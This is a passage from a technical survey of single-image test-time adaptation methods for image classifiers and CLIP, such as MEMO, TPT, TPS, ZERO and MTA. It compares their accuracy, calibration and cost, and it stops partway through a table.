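The pairwise test is less informative than it seems because it rewards confidence as well as agreement, as the table of two-view cases shows. Zhang and colleagues intended it to reward only agreement. When the views agree, the pairwise cross-entropy equals the entropy of their shared prediction, so it falls from 0.693 to 0.325 as the model becomes more certain. A loss that measured only agreement would be zero in both cases.

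Teja S and Fleuret, whose method appeared at about the same time as MEMO, did test such a loss. They make two views of each image and adapt all the weights to lower

$$L = \text{JS}(p_x, p_1, p_2) + H(p_x)$$

where $p_x$ is the prediction on the original image and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those on the views. By the identity above, this is nearly MEMO's objective. The disagreement term is the same, but the method adds the entropy of the original image's prediction alone, instead of the average over all the predictions.

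VisDA-C is a test with 12 classes in which the model trains on rendered 3D objects and then classifies real pictures. On this test, a ResNet-50 reached 44.1% accuracy without adaptation, 63.4% with the disagreement term alone and 67.1% with both terms. Rewarding agreement can thus raise accuracy substantially without any reward for confidence.

These results don't transfer directly to a single image. Teja S and Fleuret took five gradient steps on batches of 64 images, and their method became much less accurate with batches smaller than about 16. They suspect that the normalisation layers are responsible, so some of the improvement may come from the batch's normalisation statistics.

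### Which views, and how many

Without altered copies, marginal and conditional entropy are the same, and MEMO resembles the version of Tent that adapts to one image and then resets. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the mCE was 71.4 with adjusted normalisation statistics alone, 70.4 with the one-image Tent and 69.9 with MEMO. The gap between Tent and MEMO was much wider on RVT*-small, where the three figures were 48.0, 47.9 and 40.6. The altered copies appear to matter a lot for the transformer, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because Tent changes only the normalisation layers' parameters and used a different update rule on this model.

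The type of view made little difference on CIFAR. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AugMix with random crops and mirror images, the error fell from 7.3% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10.1, but rose from 19.6% to 20.2% on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix's heavier alterations therefore seem worth using mainly on corrupted images. For prompt tuning on CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that adding AugMix to crops and mirror images helped little or not at all under most distribution shifts, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A. Teja S and Fleuret got their best results with mild alterations, perhaps because these stay closer to the real image.

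Four or eight views were enough for a significant improvement on ImageNet-R. Zhang and colleagues also tried skipping the gradient step when the marginal entropy was below about 3.45, half its maximum for 1,000 classes, but this gave slightly worse results on the validation corruptions.

### Larger networks on ImageNet-A

MEMO's largest gain on ImageNet-A came from a very broadly trained network, the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101. Zhang and colleagues also applied MEMO to the ImageNet-trained version, and the table gives error rates for both.

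| | Trained on ImageNet alone | Pretrained on Instagram images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 90.0% | 54.9% |
| Test-time augmentation | 83.2% | 49.1% |
| MEMO | 84.3% | 43.2% |

For the Instagram-pretrained network, the researchers ran MEMO without the adjusted normalisation statistics, which had raised the network's error. They reused the settings from RVT*-small without further tuning, except that memory limits forced them to reduce the number of views to 32.

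The error of test-time augmentation helps to explain the difference between the columns, because it is the share of photos on which a wrong class has the highest probability in the marginal prediction. MEMO's step favours the most probable class, so it pushed towards a wrong answer on roughly 83% of the photos with the weaker network, but on only about 49% with the stronger one.

MEMO nevertheless beat test-time augmentation by 5.9 points on the stronger network, or about 440 photos. For at least that many, it gave the right answer even though a wrong class had the highest average probability across the augmented copies. A plausible reason is that the model already classified the unaltered photos correctly, and one small update wasn't enough to change those predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may combine well with large-scale pretraining, but a single network is weak evidence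 for that.

### Time and memory

On a ResNet-50, MEMO took 0.9746 seconds per image with 64 views and 0.1037 seconds with four, compared with 0.0252 seconds for single-point batch-normalisation adaptation. These measurements are from 2022, on a machine with one NVIDIA TITAN RTX GPU and four Intel Xeon processors. With 64 views, one pass through ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images would take this machine 42 days. Newer hardware would be faster, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

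With 64 views, the gradient and the final prediction added only about 0.2 seconds to the time for test-time augmentation, so making the altered copies in parallel could save much of the total. With four views, the gradient and the final prediction took a larger share, about 0.04 of the 0.10 seconds.

MEMO also needs more memory than averaging, because computing a gradient requires keeping the network's intermediate results for every view. A busy service can ordinarily classify many users' images in one pass through the network, since they all use the same weights. After MEMO's step, each image has its own version of the weights, so the final predictions can't share a pass in the usual way.

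### What happens without the reset

Restoring the weights discards anything useful the model gained from an image, which seems wasteful if the next image was taken in the same fog. But accumulating the changes led to the single constant label in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary trials.

MEMO's objective does not penalize a model for predicting the same class for every image. A model that always predicts "dog" with certainty has a marginal entropy of zero, because its predictions are confident and agree across all the views. A perfect classifier would also score zero. One small step from a trained model keeps the network far from this constant prediction, but thousands of accumulated steps can reach it.

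Research on Tent and related methods has identified several routes to this kind of collapse. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that can lower entropy without improving predictions. One is to inflate the logits. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and an entropy of 0.83. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) gives (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) and an entropy of 0.44, without changing the order of the classes. The other shortcut is to shift all predictions towards one dominant class.

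When Chen and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with images from ImageNet-C's most severe snow corruption, the logits grew rapidly and increasingly pointed in a common direction, and the model collapsed. Some methods try to prevent this by skipping unreliable images, but they argue that filtering isn't sufficient, because a constant answer also minimises the entropy of the predictions for the remaining images. Their method, ZeroSiam, adds a small layer and penalises differences between the predictions with and without it. The layer learns from the whole stream of images, so ZeroSiam isn't a single-input method.

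Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace the bias towards dominant classes to the formula for entropy. With $z_y$ for the logit of class $y$, entropy is the sum of two terms:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y z_y + \log\sum_y e^{z_y}$$

Lowering $-\sum_y p_y z_y$ raises the logits of classes that already have high probabilities. Lowering $\log\sum_y e^{z_y}$ limits this effect by pushing all the logits down, especially those of the leading classes. The balance between the terms creates two problems. The gradient shrinks towards zero as a prediction approaches certainty, so the images with the most confident predictions contribute least to the adaptation. Over many images, the predictions also drift towards classes that are easy for the model. Ma and colleagues saw this drift in a vision transformer that had adapted to noisy images, even though every class was equally common in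 the test set.

Accumulated updates can help or hurt, depending on the model. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Tent raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.5% to 40.0% when it adapted to each type of corruption separately, but left it at 31.2% when the corruptions came in a continuous stream. For the vision transformer, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 53.1% with separate corruptions and to 58.6% with the continuous stream.

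Methods for long streams try to keep some of what the model has learned. According to *RDumb++* (2026), an earlier method called RDumb restores the original weights at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps, which may be too soon or too late. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset and recovers slowly. The paper proposes resetting only when collapse seems likely, and giving priority to the layers nearest the output. MEMO avoids these timing problems by resetting after every image, but it never improves with experience.

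To counter the drift towards easy classes, Ma and colleagues track how often the model predicts each class and push against the most frequent ones. This raises the entropy of the average prediction over different images, which they call marginal entropy. MEMO uses the same term for the entropy of the average prediction over views of one image, which it lowers. With only one photo, MEMO cannot distinguish a "dog" prediction that reflects the photo from one that arises because the model now favours "dog" for every image.

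## Tuning a small part of a vision-language model on one image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) lowers the same kind of entropy as MEMO, but it adjusts only about 2,000 numbers, all in the text that CLIP compares with the image. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, and papers from 2026 still use it as a baseline.

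### How test-time prompt tuning works

CLIP's text encoder first replaces each word of a class's sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", with a vector of 512 numbers, so the words "a photo of a" become 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers. TPT adjusts these numbers and keeps the class names and both encoders fixed. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to real words, but the encoder can still process them. If the image is a drawing, the adjustment should ideally move the vectors towards a better description of drawings than "a photo of a".

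For each image, TPT goes through six steps:

1. Make 63 random crops, enlarge them to full size and add the original, which gives 64 views.
2. Run CLIP on all the views with the prompt "a photo of a".
3. Keep the most confident tenth, meaning the six views whose predictions have the lowest entropy.
4. Average the predictions on these six views and take one gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
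5. Classify the original image with the new prompt.
6. Restore the old prompt.

Step 3 is confidence selection, the main difference from MEMO's objective. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the prompt vectors, $B$ for the number of views and $\rho$ for the share to keep, TPT minimises the entropy of

$$\tilde p_{\mathbf v}(y|x) = \frac{1}{\rho B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[H(p_i)\le h\big]\;p_{\mathbf v}(y|a_i(x))$$

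The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for views whose entropy is at most $h$ and 0 for the rest. TPT sets the threshold $h$ separately for each test image, using only that image's views, so that a share $\rho$ of them passes.

TPT uses AdamW with a learning rate of 0.005. The first step after a reset depends mostly on the gradients' signs, so each of the 2,048 tuned numbers moves by about 0.005 for every image.

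Shu and colleagues chose to tune the prompt because changing CLIP's weights can damage the features it learned from its large training set. To check this choice, they compared tuning the prompt with tuning the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model, searching for the best learning rate and number of steps for each. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain, and the image encoder gave the worst result.

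### Why crops make selection necessary

AugMix's edits usually keep most of the picture in view, but a random crop can miss the object entirely. Suppose a photo shows a dog on a lawn, and CLIP classifies it as either "dog" or "sheep". Three of ten crops contain the dog, and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on each. The other seven show only grass, and CLIP gives "dog" 0.3 on each, perhaps because it associates grass with sheep. The average probability for "dog" is 0.45, so a tuning step that lowers the entropy of this average pushes the prediction towards "sheep". The crops with the dog have lower entropy than the grass crops (0.50 against 0.61), so keeping only the three most confident crops leaves the ones with the dog, and the step then pushes the prediction towards "dog".

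Selecting low-entropy crops works only if the model's predictions are uncertain when the object is missing. If CLIP gave "sheep" a probability of 0.9 on the grass crops, their entropy would be 0.33, and selection would discard every crop that shows the dog.

Misleading crops are common enough to affect accuracy. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaging the predictions over all 64 views lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 56.2% to 51.3%. TPT reached 57.5% without selection and 59.1% with it. Selection helped most on ImageNet-A, where it raised TPT's accuracy from 23.7% to 26.7%.

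Shu and colleagues also added selection to MEMO on an ordinary ResNet-50. They used the test sets described earlier, plus ImageNet-V2 (10,000 newly collected photographs) and ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 black-and-white sketches). The table gives accuracy.

| Views that MEMO keeps | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
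| All | 77.2% | 0.8% | 65.0% | 41.3% | 27.7% |
| Half | 77.7% | 1.2% | 65.8% | 42.3% | 28.6% |
| A tenth | 77.4% | 2.6% | 65.4% | 42.9% | 28.0% |

Keeping a tenth of the views gave the highest average accuracy over the five sets, 43.3% compared with 42.4% for MEMO without selection. Most of this gain came from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and keeping half the views worked better on the other three sets. The benefit of selection therefore isn't specific to CLIP or to prompts, but the best cutoff depends on the data, and a user with one photo can't tell which cutoff is best.

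### TPT's results in 2022

The next table shows Shu and colleagues' results for CLIP with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, as its image encoder. CoOp, an older method, learns the prompt vectors from labelled images, here 16 per ImageNet class.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one sentence per class | 66.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
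| CLIP, 80 sentences per class | 68.3% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% |
| CoOp | 71.5% | 49.7% | 64.2% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| TPT | 69.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% |

TPT raised average accuracy on the four shifted sets (all but ImageNet) from 57.2% to 60.8%, compared with 59.3% for CoOp. CoOp did better than TPT on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are most like CoOp's training images.

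The 80 hand-written sentences did slightly better than TPT on both renditions and sketches, and a user can encode them once and reuse them for every image. TPT's average is still higher, mostly because it leads by nearly five points on ImageNet-A. A plausible reason for this lead is that many photos in that set have misleading surroundings, which a crop can remove.

On ten other datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, cars and textures, TPT raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 65.1%, while using the 80 sentences raised it to 64.6%. On satellite images, changing the wording helped far more than tuning. The 80 sentences raised accuracy from 42.0% to 50.4%, while TPT raised it to only 42.4%.

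TPT took 0.25 seconds per image, compared with 0.10 for ordinary CLIP. Its gains levelled off at about 64 views, though eight views already brought more than two points. Shu and colleagues chose the settings for the shifted sets on labelled images from ImageNet's validation set. (Other researchers have since questioned whether the gradient step is what produces the gain.)

### Adjusting attention weights

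Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization*, return to the image encoder, the part that had given the worst result in Shu and colleagues' test. Their method, TTL, changes the attention layers, in which a transformer combines information from different patches of the image. Each of these layers contains large weight matrices. TTL leaves such a matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin ones:

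$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. An unrestricted change to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million adjustable numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they have 8,000. This technique, low-rank adaptation, is common in fine-tuning language models. TTL applies it to two kinds of attention matrix in the last three layers of the image encoder, for a total of about 36,000 adjustable numbers in a model with 124 million.

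On ImageNet-A, Imam and colleagues found that low-rank changes worked best in the image encoder. Shu and colleagues found the opposite, but they tuned the whole encoder. The two findings are compatible if the results depend on how far one unlabelled image can move the encoder's features.

TTL also drops confidence selection and uses all 64 views. It lowers a weighted average of their separate entropies, where each view's weight depends on its entropy. The paper's formulas leave it unclear whether confident or uncertain views get more weight. Because TTL lowers the entropy of each view, not the entropy of their average prediction, its loss doesn't directly penalise disagreement between views.

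TTL averaged 62.8% on the four shifted sets, compared with 60.7% for TPT in the same paper. About 70% of that advantage comes from ImageNet-A. The 7.5-point gain over unadapted CLIP is harder to interpret, because CLIP scored 55.3% in this paper, about two points lower than in Shu and colleagues' experiments.

Tests on the ten other datasets separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of the low-rank matrices:

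| What the method adjusts | TPT's loss or plain entropy | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| Low-rank changes in the image encoder | 64.5% | 65.4% |

The weighted loss adds 0.9 points in both rows, and tuning the image encoder instead of the prompt adds about 0.5. Most of TTL's advantage on these datasets therefore comes from its weighted loss.

### Shifting the class vectors

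TPT is expensive mainly because its gradient has to pass through the text encoder for every class. With 1,000 classes, that means 1,000 sentences for each image. Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Just Shift It*, avoid this by adjusting the text encoder's output instead of its input. Their method, TPS, computes one vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ for each class in advance, then learns a shift $\mathbf{s}_c$ for it:

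$$\mathbf{w}'_c = \frac{\mathbf{w}_c+\mathbf{s}_c}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_c+\mathbf{s}_c\rVert}$$

All the shifts start at zero. Like TPT, TPS makes 64 views of the image, keeps the most confident tenth and takes one step to lower the entropy of their average prediction. This step tends to move the vectors of the leading classes towards the image's features and the other vectors away from them. TPS then classifies the original image and discards the shifts. The stored class vectors depend only on the class names, so reusing them carries no information from one test image to the next.

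With 1,000 classes, TPS adjusts many more numbers than TPT, but its gradient has a much shorter path. Sui and colleagues found that on ImageNet, TPS ran more than ten times as fast as TPT and used less than a tenth of the memory. TPS took about 65 milliseconds regardless of the number of classes, while TPT's running time grew in proportion to that number.

Starting from the prompt "a photo of a", TPS averaged 61.6% on the four shifted sets, compared with 60.8% for TPT. The paper's headline figure of 64.2% also relies on better class vectors, which combine the 80 sentences with GPT-4 descriptions of each class. Those vectors alone reached 59.9%. On the ten other datasets, TPS with the plain prompt averaged 64.4%, below the 65.1% that Shu and colleagues reported for TPT.

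Sui and colleagues also tried more flexible adjustments. Letting TPS rescale the class vectors as well as shift them made almost no difference. Computing the scales and shifts with an extra adjustable layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, apparently because one image is not enough to tune that many new weights.

### Variants that leave the category

TTL and TPS, unlike other descendants of TPT, are single-input methods because they reset after each image and work on an ordinary CLIP model.

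PromptAlign adjusts prompts for both the text and the image encoder. Besides lowering entropy, it moves the statistics of the test image's features towards those of CLIP's training data. That data isn't public, so PromptAlign uses ImageNet as a proxy. A user could compute these statistics once, before any test image arrives, but PromptAlign also starts from prompts already trained on labelled images. When Imam and colleagues ran it without those prompts, it averaged 52.7% on the four shifted sets, below unadapted CLIP's 55.3%. PromptAlign therefore depends on special training. TPT improves CLIP without trained prompts, though starting from CoOp's raised its average to 62.8%.

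In *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found that aligning with ImageNet's statistics as a proxy worked well only on variants of ImageNet. On other datasets it brought little improvement or reduced accuracy.

Several variants don't meet the single-input condition because they carry information from one image to the next. HisTPT draws on earlier prompts, and DynaPrompt keeps a buffer of prompts and selects which to tune for each new image. D²TPT, from Song and colleagues, caches the features of confidently classified test images, much as TDA does. These designs address a weakness of TPT, which can't detect from one image that a confident prediction is wrong.

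### How lower entropy causes overconfidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A model is well calibrated if this number matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts $n$ predictions into groups $G_1,\ldots,G_M$ by confidence, then compares accuracy with mean confidence in each group:

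$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|G_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(G_m)-\text{conf}(G_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gets 48 of 60 right (80%) with an average confidence of 90%, and 24 of the other 40 right (60%) with an average confidence of 60%. The first group has a gap of 10 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10% = 6%. ECE doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that is right 10% of the time and always has 10% confidence has an ECE of zero.

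Lowering the entropy of a prediction generally raises its confidence, whether or not the prediction is right. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* by looking only at images whose predicted class stays the same after adaptation. On ImageNet-A, TPT left the class unchanged for 83% of images. Accuracy on these images stays the same by definition, but mean confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. TPS left the class unchanged for 66% of images, and on those images confidence rose by 29.7 points and ECE by 20.3.

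The more accurate successors to TPT are much worse calibrated. On the four shifted sets, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 5.0% for unadapted CLIP, 11.9% for TPT, 27.2% for TPS and 34.3% for TTL. Unadapted CLIP's confidence would therefore be a better basis than TTL's for deciding which predictions a person should check.

### Spreading the class vectors apart

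The first well-known remedy is C-TPT, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2024. They noticed that well-calibrated prompts tend to produce class vectors farther apart, so C-TPT adds a term to TPT's loss that rewards distance between the class vectors and their common centre. The term depends only on the text, so C-TPT can still adapt to a single image without labels. Later methods, such as O-TPT, reward wide angles between the vectors instead.

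Liang and colleagues ran these methods again alongside their own, CoTS and E-CoTS. The table gives averages over the four shifted sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 57.2% | 5.0% |
| TPT | 60.7% | 11.9% |
| C-TPT | 59.3% | 6.7% |
| O-TPT | 57.5% | 5.0% |
| CoTS | 60.7% | 5.3% |
| E-CoTS | 63.0% | 5.4% |

C-TPT removes most of the calibration error that TPT adds but loses about 40% of TPT's accuracy gain. O-TPT's accuracy and ECE are almost the same as unadapted CLIP's, so its added term may improve calibration largely by limiting the effect of the adaptation.

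### Correcting the temperature afterwards

The newer remedies leave TPT's step alone and correct its output by dividing all the logits by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the prediction less confident. It can't change the chosen class, because the ratio between any two classes' probabilities is

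$$\frac{q_a(T)}{q_b(T)} = \exp\left(\frac{z_a-z_b}{T}\right)$$

If class $a$ has the higher logit, the exponent is positive for every positive $T$, so the ratio is greater than 1. A higher temperature brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so the ranking of classes stays the same. For example, $T=2$ turns logits of (4, 2, 0) into (2, 1, 0), which reverses the doubling in the earlier example of inflated logits, and the first class still has the highest logit.

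Ordinary temperature scaling fits one value of $T$ to labelled data and uses it for all images. Two papers from August and September 2026 instead set $T$ for each image without labels, using CLIP's prediction before adaptation as the reference.

ZAEC, the August method from Jiang and colleagues, compares the prediction's entropy before and after adaptation. If adaptation lowered the entropy, ZAEC finds the smallest temperature that restores the earlier value. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged. Entropy rises steadily with temperature, so a simple search can find the right temperature. For example, if the entropy was 0.83 before adaptation and the adapted logits are (4, 2, 0), which have an entropy of 0.44, the search gives $T=2$.

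On the four shifted sets, ZAEC lowered TPT's average ECE from 12.1% to 5.6% and TPS's from 28.5% to 8.2%. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered them only to 6.7% and 14.1%, even though it used labels, probably because a single temperature can't suit every image when adaptation inflates confidence more for some images than for others.

The September method, CoTS, matches confidence instead of entropy. It takes the crops on which the adapted model is most confident, leaves out the original image, and finds the temperature that brings the adapted confidence on these crops closest to CLIP's earlier confidence on the same crops:

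$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\left(\max_k q_k^{(i)}(T) - \max_k p_k^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of selected crops, $q^{(i)}(T)$ is the adapted and rescaled prediction on crop $i$, and $p^{(i)}$ is CLIP's prediction before adaptation. CoTS then applies this temperature to the prediction on the original image. It needs no labels and adds about 0.05 seconds per image to TPT's 0.2. It more than halves TPT's ECE without changing accuracy (see the table). With TTL, it lowers the ECE from 34.3% to 9.4%.

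E-CoTS also combines the corrected prediction on the original image with the average over the selected crops. This can change the chosen class, because the crops may yield a different one. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 2.2 points, again mainly because of ImageNet-A, where it rose from 54.6% to 60.7%. Average accuracy on a separate group of 11 datasets (ImageNet and ten others) barely changed, from 65.19% to 65.22%.

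Both corrections assume that unadapted CLIP is well calibrated, which isn't always true. CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, so TPT's extra confidence lowered the ECE there from 5.1% to 3.6%. ZAEC then raised it to 4.3%. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on 11 datasets, ZAEC also worsened TPT's calibration on two others, although it reduced the average ECE from 9.3% to 4.7%.

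The opposite problem appears on ImageNet-A when CLIP has a ResNet-50 image encoder. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this model had an ECE of 21.2% before adaptation and 31.0% after TPT. CoTS reduced it to 17.5%, which is still far too high for the confidence to be useful. A user can apply either correction without labels, but needs labelled examples of a new kind of image to check whether CLIP's original confidence is reliable on it.

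## Choosing among views without changing the model

TPT uses its most confident views to adjust the prompt, then classifies the original image with the new prompt. CLIP has already made predictions on those views before the gradient step, and two methods from 2024, ZERO and MTA, combine these predictions directly into an answer. They change none of CLIP's parameters, so they need no gradients and have nothing to reset between images.

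### ZERO: a vote among confident views

*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZERO, a simple baseline for methods like TPT. Like TPT, ZERO makes 64 views, runs CLIP on them and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then sets the softmax temperature to zero, which puts all of each remaining view's probability on its top class. Finally, it adds up the probabilities across these views and predicts the class with the highest total.

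The temperature $T$ divides the logits, as in the calibration methods for TPT. With logits of (2, 1, 0), lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the first class's probability from 0.67 to 0.99995. As $T$ approaches zero, this probability approaches 1, and adding up probabilities becomes the same as counting votes:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i\in S}\,\lim_{T\to 0^+} q_c^{(i)}(T) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[c = \arg\max_k p_i(k)\big]$$

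Here $S$ is the set of selected views, $p_i$ is the ordinary prediction on view $i$, and $q^{(i)}(T)$ is the same prediction at temperature $T$. Selection has to come first because every view has zero entropy at zero temperature.

A vote can reverse the result of an average, as in the cat and dog example with three views. Farina and colleagues prefer the vote because CLIP is overconfident on crops. They found that its expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet rose from 1.9% on the original images to 13.2% on the six most confident views of each image. On ImageNet-A it rose from 8.3% to 22.2%. Accuracy on the views was similar or better. Selection explains part of the rise in ECE, since keeping the most confident views raises average confidence even if those views are no easier to classify.

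When classes tie, ZERO goes through the remaining views, from most to least confident, until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried six other tie-breaking rules and found no consistent difference.

### The argument for dropping the gradient step

The case for ZERO is that lowering the entropy of the average prediction rarely changes its leading class, and that the average prediction is more accurate than the prediction on the original image. If both claims hold, tuning the prompt and then classifying the original image should do no better than using the untuned average's leading class.

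Farina and colleagues prove the first claim under two conditions. Let $\hat c$ be the leading class of the average before tuning, and $\delta_i$ the amount by which tuning lowers its probability on view $i$. After tuning, the average probability of $\hat c$ is

$$\bar p_{\text{after}}(\hat c) = \bar p_{\text{before}}(\hat c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

The first condition is that tuning lowers the entropy to zero, which leaves one class with all the probability. The second is that the average drop is smaller than the starting probability, so $\hat c$ still has some probability left and must be that class.

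This proof doesn't cover TPT as people use it, because a single step leaves the entropy well above zero. Farina and colleagues got stronger evidence by running TPT. The leading class of the average stayed the same for 91.2% to 96.8% of images, depending on the dataset, with the lowest rate on ImageNet-Sketch and the highest on ImageNet-R. Even among the 10% of ImageNet images with the most uncertain average, it stayed the same more than 82% of the time.

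The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The claim assumes that predictions on different views are independent, which is not true for views of one photo. To support it, Farina and colleagues averaged predictions over different photos of the same class instead of views of one photo. The claim also requires CLIP to be about as accurate on the views as on the original, and whether it is depends on the kind of image.

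### ZERO's accuracy and speed

The table gives Farina and colleagues' results for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. The last column gives the average across the ten datasets of flowers, cars, textures and other subjects. ZERO kept 30% of the views (about 19), a share the researchers chose using ImageNet's validation images.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Ten others |
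|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 63.6% |
| TPT | 69.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| ZERO | 69.3% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| ZERO with seven sentences per class | 71.2% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 80.8% | 50.6% | 65.5% |

On the four shifted sets, ZERO averages 62.3% and TPT 60.8%. Nearly four-fifths of that lead comes from ImageNet-A, and on the other sets the two methods are less than a point apart. ZERO can easily use several sentences per class because it only needs the finished class vectors, whereas TPT tunes the words of a single sentence.

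ZERO's clearer advantage is that it needs less time and memory. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, compared with 0.57 seconds and 17.7 gigabytes for TPT. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, by Jiang and colleagues, reports a much smaller gap in time over the whole ImageNet test, with 5.42 hours for ZERO and 7.76 for TPT. But in the same comparison, running CLIP on 64 views of every image took only 1.65 hours, and ZERO adds little more than sorting and counting, so the 5.42 hours probably reflects the program they used.

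ZERO's worst results are on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where it reached 34.3%, compared with 42.0% for unadapted CLIP and 42.9% for TPT. On the other nine datasets, ZERO averages slightly more than TPT (67.5% against 67.2%). The crops are the likely cause, because voting can't correct an error that most of the confident views share. CLIP classified only 35.2% of the most confident EuroSAT views correctly, and for one picture of a forest, it labelled all three of the most confident views "highway or road", with probabilities of 0.73 to 0.76.

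The other nine datasets show the same pattern. The more accuracy CLIP lost on the confident views, the less ZERO gained, with a rank correlation of −0.95. ZERO improved accuracy on photos of cars, perhaps because a crop can enlarge a logo or lettering, but did slightly worse than unadapted CLIP on flowers and pets. Measuring CLIP's accuracy loss requires labelled images, so a user with a single photo can't find out whether voting will help.

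### MTA: looking for a cluster of views

*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) presents MTA, a method that chooses among views without a confidence threshold. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces. If most crops show the same object, their embeddings should lie close together, and the embeddings of crops that miss it should lie farther away. MTA looks for the point where the embeddings are densest and compares it with the class vectors, as CLIP normally does with an image's embedding.

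The search uses an older technique called mean shift. It starts from a point $\mathbf m$ and repeatedly moves it to a weighted average of the embeddings $\mathbf v_i$. In outline, the update is

$$\mathbf m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i\,K(\mathbf v_i-\mathbf m)\,\mathbf v_i}{\sum_i w_i\,K(\mathbf v_i-\mathbf m)}$$

where $K$ is large for embeddings near $\mathbf m$ and small for distant ones. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number and four views have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their mean is 4. If $K$ counts only values within 5 of the current point, the next average leaves out 10 and moves to 2, where it stays. The outlier no longer has any influence.

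Zanella and Ben Ayed call the weight $w_i$ an inlierness score. It measures how well view $i$ fits in with the other views. MTA adjusts these scores jointly with its search for the dense point, so a poor view loses influence without a fixed cutoff.

Selecting views by density can fail when most crops miss the object. In the example of the dog on the lawn, seven of the ten crops showed only grass, so the densest cluster could be the grass. Confidence selection, which uses entropy, would still pick the crops showing the dog as long as CLIP was less certain about the grass than about the dog.

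Huang and colleagues ran TPT, ZERO and MTA in a single codebase. The table gives each method's average accuracy on the four shifted sets and on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Four shifted sets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| ZERO | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| MTA | 60.8% | 25.4% |

The two ways of choosing views do equally well on the natural shifts. Neither helps on corrupted images, and ZERO lowers accuracy there by more than two points. A crop can remove a misleading background, but noise or blur affects every part of the picture.

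### Measuring each stage separately

Methods like TPT have three stages after making the views: selecting some of them, combining the predictions, and in some cases taking a gradient step. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured each stage in their 2026 audit. They computed the embeddings of 64 views per image once, stored them, and used the same embeddings in every comparison while changing one stage at a time. On ImageNet-A, the contributions were:

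| Stage | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
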